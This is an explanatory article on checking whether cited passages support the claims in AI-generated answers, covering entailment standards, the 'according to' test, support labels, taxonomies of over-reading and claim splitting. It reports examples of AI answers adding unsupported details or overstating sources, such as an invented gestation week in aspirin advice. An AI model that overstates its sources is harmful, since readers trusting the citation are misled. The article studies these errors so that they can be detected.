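# Checking whether a cited passage supports what an AI answer claims

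## What it means for a passage to support a claim

Citation checking means deciding whether the text an AI system cites for a statement supports that statement. Many AI products answer questions from documents, such as web pages, medical guidelines or a company's own files, and attach references so that readers can verify the answer. Even when a reference is real and on the right subject, the answer can claim more than the cited text establishes. This error is over-reading, whether or not the claim is true. Researchers have studied citation checking under several names. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, call it attribution evaluation. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use the term verifiability, which they took from Wikipedia, where editors must provide sources that fully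 support what they write.

### How an answer gets its citations

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to write. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step, in which the system finds passages from source documents that are relevant to the question and gives them to the model as input for its answer. This design does not automatically produce references, so developers have to add a way to generate them.

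Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built such a system for clinical questions about heart disease and diabetes. Their collection holds four practice guidelines. For each question, a language model uses summaries of the guidelines' sections to pick the relevant ones. The model that writes the answer then receives the question and the chosen sections. Its instructions are to answer in short prose, make each claim a sentence that stands alone, and follow each claim with a marker. The marker contains the section's identifier and a short quotation copied word for word. An interface can show it as a small number that links to the quotation.

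Commercial tools work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, the software splits each document into sentences and returns the answer in blocks. A block can contain a claim, the text cited for it, and that text's location, such as a page range in a PDF. In the May 2026 version, the company wrote that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. A valid pointer leads to text that exists, but that text may not support the claim it is cited for.

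Systems differ in when they attach the citation. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers. Among the approaches that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve sources before writing, and 18% write first and look for sources afterwards. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents. The amount of text behind a citation also varies. It is a whole document in 43% of the studies, a paragraph in 40% and a single sentence in 12%. The exact stretch of source text that a citation offers as support is called the span. If the span is long, the reader has to search it for the words that support the claim.

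An invented example will serve throughout. Someone asks what drug X does for people with diabetes, and the system retrieves this passage:

> Among 2,400 adults with type 2 diabetes followed for a year, those who took drug X were 20% less likely to be admitted to hospital. No difference was seen in patients over 65. The drug may have contributed.

The model answers:

> Drug X cuts hospital admissions by 20% in people with diabetes [1]. It works by reducing inflammation [1]. The study followed 2,400 adults for a year [1].

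Each of these sentences makes at least one claim, a statement that someone can check against a source. Liu and colleagues treat every statement about the outside world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. They exempt a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

The words beside a citation marker may be only a fragment of the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) includes an example answer about penguins in which one citation attaches only to the word "tallest". The reader needs the rest of the sentence to work out the claim to check, which is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

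### Strict and loose entailment

A span entails a claim when the claim follows from the span. "Entails" has a strict sense and a looser one, and a checker's verdicts depend heavily on which one it uses.

In formal semantics, one text entails another if the second is true in every possible circumstance where the first is true. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) used a more practical definition for a competition in which programs judged pairs of short texts. Under this definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H if people who read T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true". NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) still used this definition.

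The looser standard lets readers use ordinary knowledge. Dagan and colleagues told their annotators to assume, for instance, that a company has a chief executive, but not that Yahoo bought the firm Overture for 1.63 billion dollars. Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable. Nobody would deny that "There are Algerians in Paris" supports "There are Algerians in France", even though the first does not strictly entail the second, since Paris could conceivably belong to another country.

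The looseness has a drawback, though, as one pair from the competition shows. The text dates the first settlements on the site of Jakarta to "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD". The hypothesis is the same statement without "perhaps", and the annotators marked it as entailed. Dagan and colleagues knew that the inference was uncertain but accepted it as plausible enough for most practical purposes. That is reasonable for a search engine looking for relevant text, but a citation checker using the same rule would accept an answer that stated a guess as fact.

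Readers also disagree about what they would infer. Two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the competition's pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, then removed a further 13% of the original set as possibly controversial. A working system's answers are not filtered this way, so they still include the hard cases.

Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, argue that both definitions fail. Under the strict one, a passage that contradicts itself entails everything, because no circumstance makes it true. A set of axioms also entails every theorem that follows from it, including those whose proofs no ordinary reader could find. Under the looser one, "John entered a million-ticket raffle" entails that John lost, because a reader would infer that he most probably did, even though the text leaves the winner open. They propose that T entails H when a typical reader of T would be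 *justified* in inferring H, not just that H is likely.

That comes close to what citation checking needs. A workable rule is that a span entails a claim if a careful reader who accepts the span would have to accept the claim, given only ordinary background knowledge. By this rule, the Algerians example is an entailment, and the raffle and Jakarta examples are not. Korman and colleagues propose a somewhat looser rule. They also count "Most of the passengers survived" as entailing "Some of the passengers died", because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. But a careful reader could accept that most survived and still withhold judgement on whether any died.

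"Ordinary" knowledge depends on the audience. A chemist knows that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate and FeSO₄·7H₂O are the same compound, but most people don't. Korman and colleagues therefore define entailment relative to a group of readers. Anyone setting up a check has to choose that group beforehand.

Entailment also runs in one direction. "Sales were strong in Europe and Asia" entails "Sales were strong in Europe", but the second doesn't entail the first. Checking whether the answer entails the source can therefore establish that the answer expresses what the source says, but it can't detect anything the answer adds. In *Towards Verifiable Generation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) ran this check, testing whether the generated sentence entails the cited fact.

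A longer span can also give less support. Korman and colleagues point out that "Bill is so responsible" supports the claim that Bill is responsible until the reader sees the preceding sentence, which says that Bill has overslept again and missed the start of a meeting. In the drug X passage, the first sentence alone suggests a result for adults of any age, but the second removes that suggestion for patients over 65. A quotation that stops after the first sentence is accurate, but a checker who sees only that quotation will overestimate the support for some claims.

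### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the idea into a question that people without training in logic can answer. Their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), asks whether a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source text and s is the statement. The full definition has four conditions:

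1. The system provides the source text along with the statement.
2. The statement is interpretable in its context.
3. Its meaning, spelled out in full, is a declarative sentence that readers can understand on its own once they know the time of speaking.
4. The hearer affirms, with a chosen level of confidence, that the spelled-out statement holds according to the source.

The second and third conditions deal with answers such as "he was 25 years old". In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, that means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and this longer sentence is the one to test. The test allows a short step of reasoning, so a source that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 passes, although his age appears nowhere in it.

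In the trials, annotators first judged whether they could understand the statement with the source hidden. Rashkin and colleagues found this order crucial, because people who can see the source tend to use it to fill in what a vague statement leaves out. The annotators then saw the source and decided whether it supported *all* of the information in the statement. Their instructions were to make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys, and to fail any statement that is misleadingly worded, lacks important context or changes even a slight detail.

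The test gives clear results for two sentences in the drug X answer. "According to the passage, the study followed 2,400 adults for a year" is fair, but "According to the passage, drug X works by reducing inflammation" is not, because the passage doesn't explain how the drug works. The remaining sentence is harder to judge. The passage mentions both the 20% figure and hospital admissions, but anyone who had read to the end would hesitate to write "According to the passage, drug X cuts hospital admissions by 20%."

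Some cases are hard to judge even under strict instructions. A reader can add the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to conclude that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only if the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues accept that annotators differ in such knowledge, and collected five judgements for each item.

### Labels for degrees of support

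A yes-or-no verdict would group the sentence about admissions with the sentence about inflammation, although the passage contains most of the first and none of the second. Liu and colleagues therefore had annotators choose among three labels for each citation: *full support* if the source backs all of the information in the statement, *partial support* if it backs some, and *no support* if it backs none. They also asked whether several citations together give full support. If one page reports that cycling improves cardiovascular health and another that it lowers cholesterol, each partially supports a sentence asserting both, and together they fully support it.

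Their scheme has no separate category for contradiction, which it counts as partial or no support. Yue and colleagues sorted by type of error instead. A statement is *attributable* if the reference fully supports it, *contradictory* if it conflicts with the reference, and *extrapolatory* if the reference lacks the information to validate it. In one of their examples, a search engine gave Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31% but cited a page with the figure 3.81%, so the answer was contradictory. In another, it said that California had the highest average petrol price, at 6.34 dollars a gallon, but cited an article that lacked the California figure, so the answer was extrapolatory.

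The older label "extrapolatory" helps distinguish passages that contradict a claim from those that neither fully support nor contradict it, but it is too broad for finding over-reading. Both faulty sentences about drug X would count as extrapolatory, although one needs rewording and the other needs a different source or deletion. Some later schemes divide the category. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses the labels supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues keep the three degrees of support and add *contradicted*, for quotations that conflict with the claim. Under their four labels, the first sentence of the drug X answer is partially supported, the second is unsupported and the third is fully supported.

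A sentence can still fit two labels if the source supports one half and contradicts the other. Splitting the sentence into atomic claims, each asserting one thing, removes most of that difficulty.

### Support, truth and use

None of these labels records whether a claim is true, or whether the model took it from the source. The three questions need different evidence:

| Question | What settles it | A case where the answers differ |
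|---|---|---|
| **Support:** does the cited span entail the claim? | Reading the claim beside the span | Drug X does reduce inflammation, but the passage never mentions it: true, unsupported |
| **Truth:** is the claim correct? | Evidence about the world, including other sources | A page from the 1980s gives Bonn as Germany's capital, and a present-day answer repeats it: supported, false |
| **Use:** did the model draw on the span in writing the claim? | Experiments on the model | The model knew from training that Berlin is the capital, then cited a page that agrees: supported, true, unused |

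Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth from their test and left source quality to other measures. This makes checking manageable because a checker needs only two pieces of text and no expertise in whether drug X works. But an answer can score perfectly for support and still be full of errors if the documents are wrong or out of date.

Checking whether a model used a cited document is harder than checking whether the document supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the claim, and *faithful* if the document also causally influenced the claim. Suppose one retrieved document reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model that could name Germany's capital without either document may cite the first because it matches the answer, or the second because it contains the word "Berlin". A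 reader can catch the second citation because that document doesn't support the claim, but the first looks the same whether or not the model relied on the document. If a system writes an answer first and then searches for sources, its citations cannot reflect how it arrived at the answer.

Conversely, a document can shape an answer without containing the claim that cites it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between sources that corroborate an output and sources that contributed to it, though there the contributing sources are the model's training data. Determining whether a model relied on a retrieved passage requires experiments that change what the model receives, because comparing the finished answer with the passage can't show this.

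## The ways an answer can go beyond its source

An answer can go beyond its source in a fairly small number of ways, and a checker who knows them can look for each one. The examples below are invented. In each, a careful reader could accept the source and still doubt the claim.

| Kind | Source | Claim | Why entailment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | The library opened in 1911. | The library, a gift from a mill owner, opened in 1911. | The source has nothing about a donor. |
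| Raised strength or certainty | The new timetable may have reduced delays. | The new timetable reduced delays. | A possible effect need not be a real one. |
| Widened scope | Nurses on night shifts slept badly. | Nurses sleep badly. | Nurses on day shifts may sleep well. |
| Association turned into cause | Children with more books at home read better. | Having books at home makes children read better. | Something else, such as parents who read to them, could explain both. |
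| Changed number | The survey reached 412 households. | The survey reached 512 households. | The figures conflict. |
| Description turned into recommendation | Most clinics see these patients twice a year. | Clinics should see these patients twice a year. | Common practice may be bad practice. |
| Dropped condition or date | In 2019, residents paid 2 euros to enter. | Entry costs 2 euros. | The price may have changed, and visitors may pay more. |
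| Conclusion that no source draws | A: The village well contains arsenic. B: Kidney disease is common in the village. | Arsenic in the well is giving villagers kidney disease. | Neither source connects the two facts. |

The error in the arsenic example is easy to miss because both documents are relevant and both facts appear in them. But the claim also links the two facts, and neither document supports that link.

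### The logic of scope and strength

One way to test an inference is to look for a situation in which the source is true and the claim is false. Suppose the source is a report that some of a city's bridges need repair, and the claim is that all of them do. If only three of the city's 100 bridges need repair, the source is true and the claim is false, so "some" does not entail "all". The inference from "all" to "some" is valid as long as the city has at least one bridge.

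The same applies to certainty. A source that says "The leak caused the fire" supports an answer that says "The leak may have caused the fire". The reverse isn't true, because investigators might later trace the fire to a faulty heater. An answer that weakens its source's claim is therefore usually still supported, but one that strengthens the claim is not.

An answer can also overstate a negative finding. According to the drug X passage, "no difference was seen" in patients over 65. This does not show that the drug has no effect in older people, because a study with few older patients could miss a real effect.

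A finding about a subgroup doesn't support a claim about the whole group, because the rest of the group may differ. The drug X study covered adults with type 2 diabetes, so it doesn't show what the drug does in children or in people with type 1. It does support a claim about *some* people with diabetes.

Only some findings about a group also apply to its subgroups. If every patient in a trial recovered, then every patient over 65 recovered. But the 20% figure in the drug X passage is an average, so it does not carry over to the patients over 65.

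Many claims contain neither "some" nor "all". "People with diabetes benefit from drug X" would still be true with a few exceptions, but most readers will take it as a statement about people with diabetes in general. A checker should ask whether the cited passage supports that general statement.

### Overstating a point and adding one

Zhang and colleagues sort the shortfalls in their clinical answers into four types. A language model does the sorting, and its instructions begin with a test: is the claim's point in the quotation at all? If it isn't, the shortfall is an *unsupported addition*, however strong the wording. A claim can overstate only a point that the quotation makes. If the point is there and the claim goes further on that same point, the judge chooses among three kinds of overstatement:

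- *Strength inflation* raises the force or certainty of the point, for example from "may consider" to "should", or drops a hedge.
- *Scope inflation* widens a population that the quotation limits.
- *Causal upgrade* turns an association into a cause.

A claim is scope inflation only if the quotation contains a limit that the claim loosens or drops. If a guideline recommends a test for adults with kidney disease, "Adults should have the test" is scope inflation, but "Adults with asthma should have the test" is an addition, because the guideline contains nothing about asthma.

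In one real example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covers the advice, the dose and the purpose, but it doesn't give a starting week. Claude added that detail, and softer wording would not fix the problem.

The judge also sees the user's question and can use it to work out who or what the claim is about, but not as evidence for the claim. If a nurse asks about a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure, the cited guideline doesn't have to mention him to support the claim.

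A drawback of this rule is that the label depends on how much of the source the model quotes. Suppose a model cites only the words "those who took drug X were 20% less likely to be admitted to hospital" to support a claim about everyone with diabetes. That fragment names no population, so the judge should label the population an addition. If the model quotes the whole sentence, which names a narrower population, the judge should label the same claim scope inflation. Systems that quote short fragments will therefore tend to show more additions and fewer scope errors than systems that quote full sentences, even if their answers are identical.

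Each claim gets only one label. Overstatement takes priority over addition, and among overstatements the judge checks for a causal upgrade, then scope inflation, then strength inflation. This keeps the counts simple, but when a claim has several faults, as in the drug X answer, only one is counted.

The answer's first sentence is "Drug X cuts hospital admissions by 20% in people with diabetes." The passage reports that people who took the drug were less likely to go into hospital and that the drug "may have contributed". "Cuts" presents the drug as the cause (causal upgrade) and drops "may" (strength inflation). The sentence also widens the group from adults with type 2 diabetes to all people with diabetes and leaves out the exception for patients over 65 (scope inflation).

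Under the order of priority, the label would be causal upgrade. But a judge reading the definition literally might reject that label, because the definition requires an association word in the quotation, and "less likely" is less clearly one than "linked to". The judge would then choose scope inflation.

The second sentence, on inflammation, is an unsupported addition. The third, on the 2,400 adults, has no overstatement.

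### Measuring how far a claim overstates

These labels identify a fault without measuring its size. In one example from *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025), a source reports that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk "by up to 50% in some studies, though results can vary", and the citing sentence says that exercise "guarantees a 50% reduction". Haan's scheme classes that sentence as partially supported. In another example, the source reports inconclusive evidence that compounds in coffee may lower the risk of certain cancers, and the citing sentence says "Drinking coffee cures cancer". The scheme classes this one as unsupported. Both sentences claim more certainty than their sources do, but the second goes much further.

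Haan's third case is less convincing. The claim is that vitamin D prevents *all* cases of osteoporosis, but the source describes its effectiveness as varying. Haan labels this uncertain, but the source plainly doesn't entail "all".

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replace labels with a score from 0, for a well-stated claim, to 1, for a clearly overstated one. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and compared each with the evidence in the body of the same paper. Eight language models gave the scores, first from the paper alone and then with peer reviewers' comments. Two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims with their evidence. Their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is encouraging for such a fine-grained judgement, though the sample is small.

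To see whether the score responds to wording, James and colleagues wrote variants of one claim and kept the evidence fixed. The claim concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents sentences, and their movement during training towards the origin, where every number is zero. One of their trained models scored four versions:

| What the version asserts | Score |
|---|---|
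| Observations "suggest" that the movement is one of several processes at work | 0.1 |
| The embeddings move towards the origin, and more areas are now better defined | 0.2 |
| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.6 |
| The researchers "formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The scores rise in a sensible order. But "formally prove" both strengthens the wording and adds a claim that a mathematical proof exists, when the paper has only experiments. The score combines forceful wording with new content, so an editor can't tell from it which of the two to fix.

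A serious omission can also get a low score. The model's explanation for the 0.2 was that the claim left out the conditions under which the effect appeared. That is a minor fault in a paper on embeddings, but a medical answer that drops a condition could lead someone to take the wrong drug. The score is useful for deciding which claims to check first, but each claim still needs its own verdict.

### Nine kinds of citation error

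Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, built a finer scheme for scientific papers, with nine kinds of error:

- *Numeric Error*: the citing sentence changes a key number.
- *Opposite*: it reverses a finding from positive to negative or the other way round.
- *Entity Error*: it changes a name, place or other specific detail.
- *Tortured Phrase*: it replaces a standard term with an odd one, such as "device getting to know" for "machine learning".
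- *Over-Generalization*: it expands a specific finding into a broader claim, for example from Twitter to all social media.
- *Over-Specific*: it presents a general finding as narrower than it is.
- *Partial Evidence*: the source supports part of the claim and can't settle the rest.
- *No Evidence*: the source has nothing that supports the claim.
- *Other*: the error fits none of these.

The boundary between Over-Generalization and Partial Evidence resembles Zhang and colleagues' rule. A checker can recognise an over-generalisation from the evidence alone, because the evidence contains the narrower finding to compare with the claim. With Partial Evidence, the source covers only part of the claim. For example, one published article cited a study for the link between high body-mass index and heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, but the study didn't examine cancer.

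The two schemes match only in part:

| Kind of over-reading | Zhang and colleagues | Liu, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | Unsupported addition | Partial Evidence |
| Raised strength or certainty | Strength inflation | No separate category |
| Widened scope | Scope inflation | Over-Generalization |
| Association turned into cause | Causal upgrade | No separate category |
| Changed number | Contradicted, if the quotation has a different figure | Numeric Error |
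| Description turned into recommendation | Unsupported addition | Over-Specific, in one published example |
| Dropped condition or date | Scope inflation, if the condition limits who is covered | Over-Generalization |
| Conclusion that no source draws | Unsupported addition | Partial Evidence or No Evidence |

The nine-part scheme has no separate category for causation, which is its most important gap for checking AI answers. Its separate labels for numbers and names help because a checker can often find those errors by comparing the answer directly with the passage.

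The Over-Specific category needs some caution because a narrower claim often follows from a broader one. Narrowing is an error when it implies that the finding holds only for the smaller group, or when it applies the whole group's average to one part of it. In one example, the source lists several variables and the citing sentence leaves out some, including age and income. The shorter list misleads only if readers take it to be complete.

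The dataset contains 1,453 citations, 504 of them correct. Most of the errors are deliberate alterations of correct citations, so the dataset doesn't show how often each kind of error occurs in published work. Two annotators agreed reasonably well on the categories, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76 on 15 citations from one part of the dataset and 0.63 on 49 from the other.

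### How often human authors misreport their sources

People made these errors long before language models did. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies comparing medical articles with the sources they cited. They estimated an overall error rate of 25.4%. The rate was 11.9% for major errors, where the source doesn't fit the claim at all, and 11.5% for minor ones.

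That total is higher than the actual share of citations that are wrong. Many of the studies divided errors by the number of listed references, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. Suppose an article lists 100 references, cites them 156 times and gets 25 of those citations wrong. Dividing by references gives an error rate of 25%, but only 16% of the citations are wrong.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, corrected for this and added newer studies. Across 46 studies and about 32,000 citations, they found an error rate of 16.9%, with major errors in 8.0% of citations and minor errors in 7.8%. The correction alone lowered the rate for the original 28 studies from 25.4% to 17.0%, so the drop doesn't mean that citations became more accurate. They found no improvement since the 1980s. *Accuracy of cited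 “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction for original research articles and reported a rate of 14.5%.

About one medical citation in six is faulty, but not every fault is a claim that goes beyond its source. Some faulty citations point to a review article instead of the original study, and a support checker would pass these if the review contains the claim. Minor errors are also hard to judge. In the one study that reported agreement on them separately, kappa was only 0.26. In a typical minor error, reported in an early study by De Lacey and colleagues, an article referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

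One case shows how an answer can turn a description into advice. In *What about N?*, Carlsen and Glenton (2011) reviewed 220 health papers from 2008 that used focus groups (moderated discussions to collect research data) to find out how many groups researchers ran and why. Among the papers that gave a number, the average was 8.4 groups, the median was 5 and the range was 1 to 96. Of the 220 papers, 183 gave no reason for their number of groups.

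Carlsen and Glenton did not recommend a sample size, and suggested that poor reporting might be due to a lack of clear, evidence-based guidance. Other researchers nevertheless cited the paper as guidance. In a follow-up, *When “Normal” Becomes Normative* (2019), they examined 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% used its descriptive figures to justify their own sample size. One article quoted by Liu, Zhou and colleagues defended its three focus groups as "a number recommended in recently published studies".

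The mistake is easier to understand because the original paper's background section reports that textbooks generally recommend two to five groups for each category of participants. But Carlsen and Glenton present this as other people's rule of thumb, and add that the right number depends on the research question. An article relying on this advice should have cited the textbooks.

The 50.7% figure is weak evidence about citations in general, because the researchers studied this paper after noticing that others were misusing it. Baethge and Jergas exclude studies of single papers for that reason. The nine-part scheme also lacks a category that fits this case. Liu, Zhou and colleagues file it under Over-Specific, although the citing author's mistake was to present common practice as a recommendation.

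### Which inferences to allow

A checker that rejected every difference between a claim and its source would reject ordinary good writing, so it needs rules for several kinds of inference before checking starts.

**Rounding.** One source in the dataset of Liu, Zhou and colleagues gives 1,593 annotations for a new collection and 1,315 for an older one, a difference of 278, but the citing sentence gives the difference as 300. The annotators marked this as a Numeric Error, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. The annotators were right about the sentence as written, since nothing in it shows that 300 is rounded. "Nearly 300" would have been fine. Rounding should also never move a figure across an important threshold, such as a dose limit or the line between 49.6% and a majority.

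**Arithmetic.** An answer can include a calculation if the source contains all the inputs and the calculation is valid for what they measure. If a passage says that drug X lowered the risk of hospital admission by 20% in a study of 2,400 adults, an answer that multiplied the two numbers and reported 480 prevented admissions would fail. The 20% compares the risk in people who took the drug with the risk in those who didn't, and the passage doesn't give the size of each group or the number of people admitted.

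**Paraphrase.** Haan accepts "contains approximately 20,000 protein-coding genes" as a paraphrase of "encodes about 20,000", which is uncontroversial. Removing an attribution is riskier. Haan's software shortens "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" to "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". That is harmless if the cited source asserts the result itself. If the source only reports that Smith found it, perhaps before criticising the study, the shorter sentence is over-reading.

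Some citations illustrate a statement without proving it. Jergas and Baethge discuss the claim that "for a long time psychiatrists have debated" some question. Strictly, this claim needs a source that describes the long debate. Jergas and Baethge also accepted references that were contributions to the debate, which a strict checker would mark as not supporting the claim. They believe most other researchers in the field judged citations the same way.

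**Common knowledge.** *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of AI-written summaries, labels an addition *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, so that a reader accepts or welcomes it. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), Ding, Luo and colleagues consider this category too subjective. They also object that the "generic hearer" in the test of Rashkin and colleagues hides differences in what real annotators know.

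In one example, an article mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but other readers may not.

Ding and colleagues classify a sentence as *Out-Dependent* when the document alone does not entail it but the document and outside knowledge together do. Knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge. Annotators had to give a web source for the missing fact. In a set of 2,044 summary sentences, an average of about 9% per model fell into this class.

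The Out-Dependent class is broader than the golf example suggests. It includes any sentence that outside knowledge entails by itself, because the document and outside knowledge together entail that sentence too. A true fact about Augusta's climate would therefore be Out-Dependent even if the article didn't mention the weather. A citation checker should separate this case from the green-jacket sentence, where outside knowledge connects the source to the claim. In the climate sentence, outside knowledge supplies the whole claim, so the citation adds no support. Both sentences are true, but both are over-reading if the intended readers don't have the outside knowledge.

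**Expert inference.** In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the claim is that certain statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, can reduce LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quotation contains the phrase "high-intensity LDL-C reductions" but no percentage. To a cardiologist the two are nearly the same, because "high-intensity" statin treatment is defined as treatment expected to lower LDL cholesterol by at least half. A patient would have no way to infer the percentage from the quotation, so the same claim could pass in a tool for specialists and fail in one for the public. The claim also includes specific doses that the quotation lacks, and these would need separate support in either tool.

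Even people who agree on the audience can disagree about an inference. In a case from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, a source describes training data for an "intent classifier", a program that works out what a user wants, and the citing sentence says the data includes "user questions". The annotators accepted this as implied but flagged it as borderline. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol marked it as Partial Evidence because the source never mentions questions. Three of the eight models tested accepted the citation, and five rejected it. The annotators' inference is plausible, but users can also express what they want as commands, so a careful reader could accept the source and still doubt that the data contained questions.

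## Splitting the answer into claims and finding the span for each

A checker compares a claim with the source text cited for it, but an answer rarely comes in that form. One sentence can make several claims, "it" can refer to something two sentences back, and a single citation can stand for a whole paragraph. The preparation has six steps:

1. Remove the citation markers and record where each one stood.
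2. Drop sentences that contain nothing to check.
3. Split the remaining sentences into claims.
4. Rewrite each claim so that readers can understand it on its own (decontextualisation).
5. Pair each claim with its citations.
6. Fetch the original text behind each citation.

A mistake at any step can look like a mistake in the answer. For example, if the splitter adds a detail, the checker will attribute the error to the answer.

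### Cleaning the answer

Zhang and colleagues first convert the answer to plain text, because a heading or the "1." of a numbered list would otherwise count as a sentence. They then remove the citation markers and store their positions before dividing the text into sentences, because each marker contains a quotation whose full stops would create false sentence breaks. Their software discards anything shorter than 15 characters, and a language model picks out the sentences that make a clinical claim.

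Answers based on web pages need more work because their citations come in many formats. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a parser for research reports. It recognises numbered markers, footnotes and links, and expands a range such as "[1-3]" into three citations. It also removes code blocks, where a number in brackets usually isn't a citation.

Removing markers can leave very little to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put quoted evidence directly into its answer and made few claims of its own. Only 345 of its 792 sentences passed Zhang and colleagues' claim filter, compared with 658 of 674 for Claude Opus 5. A support rate for Haiku therefore covers less than half of its sentences, so a report should also include the number of sentences the filter dropped.

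People can find it hard to agree on which sentences contain a checkable claim. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three annotators sorted 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers by whether they contained a factual claim. In the first practice round, their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements. They found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences.

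Many sentences mix checkable and uncheckable content. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two facts and an opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, rewrites such sentences to keep only the facts.

However, a filter designed for fact-checking can remove claims that a citation check needs. Metropolitansky and Larson treat a recommendation such as "Clinics should see these patients twice a year" as unverifiable, because no evidence can show that it is true or false. But a reader can easily check whether the cited guideline makes that recommendation, and turning a description into a recommendation is a common kind of over-reading. A citation checker should therefore keep any recommendation that carries a citation.

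### Splitting sentences into atomic claims

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-copied method for checking text claim by claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software divides a text into sentences and asks a language model to break each one into "independent facts", giving it eight worked examples to imitate. It then checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. The text's score is the percentage of facts that the source supports.

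A FActScore depends on the splitter as well as the text. Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same set of machine-written biographies and got different scores. The splitters also differed in how finely they divided the text. One averaged 20 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, and another averaged 42.

A good split of the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" has four claims: that Babbage was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. A splitter can go wrong by leaving out "food critic", by adding that Babbage was a dancer, or by keeping "philosopher and food critic" in one claim.

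Metropolitansky and Larson judge a set of extracted claims by three criteria:

- **Entailment:** if the answer is true, every extracted claim must be true.
- **Coverage:** the claims include the answer's checkable content and leave out the rest.
- **Decontextualisation:** each claim contains the context needed to check it correctly.

Wanner and colleagues recommend testing whether the original answer sentence entails each claim extracted from it, and discarding any claim that fails. This test doesn't involve the cited source. On average, it removed 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography that their own splitter produced. A splitter based on grammatical analysis did much worse, and turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

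To measure coverage, Metropolitansky and Larson break each sentence into its separate pieces of information and use a language model to decide which are checkable and which appear in the extracted claims. The share of checkable pieces that appear is the *extraction coverage*. For the flag sentence, a splitter that returns "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" scores zero because it loses both numbers. They compared Claimify with three other tools, all running on GPT-4o:

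| Tool | Extracted claims that the answer entails | Extraction coverage | Uncheckable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful to the answer, but they miss 44% of its checkable content, so any errors there go undetected. DnD misses the least but adds the most content that isn't in the answer. Claimify has the best balance of coverage and faithfulness, though its makers also designed the test.

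Metropolitansky and Larson don't score how finely a tool splits, because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim for each state, but someone could also extract "California exists". For citation checking, a sensible rule is to split a claim only when the source could support one part without supporting the other.

### Splitting too finely or too coarsely

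Splitting a sentence too finely can hide the over-reading that the checker is looking for. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Patients who took drug X went into hospital less often because of the drug", but the cited passage says only that the drug "may have contributed". A splitter might return two claims, "Patients took drug X" and "These patients went into hospital less often". The passage supports both, so the sentence passes, but neither claim includes "because of the drug", which is the part that overstates the passage.

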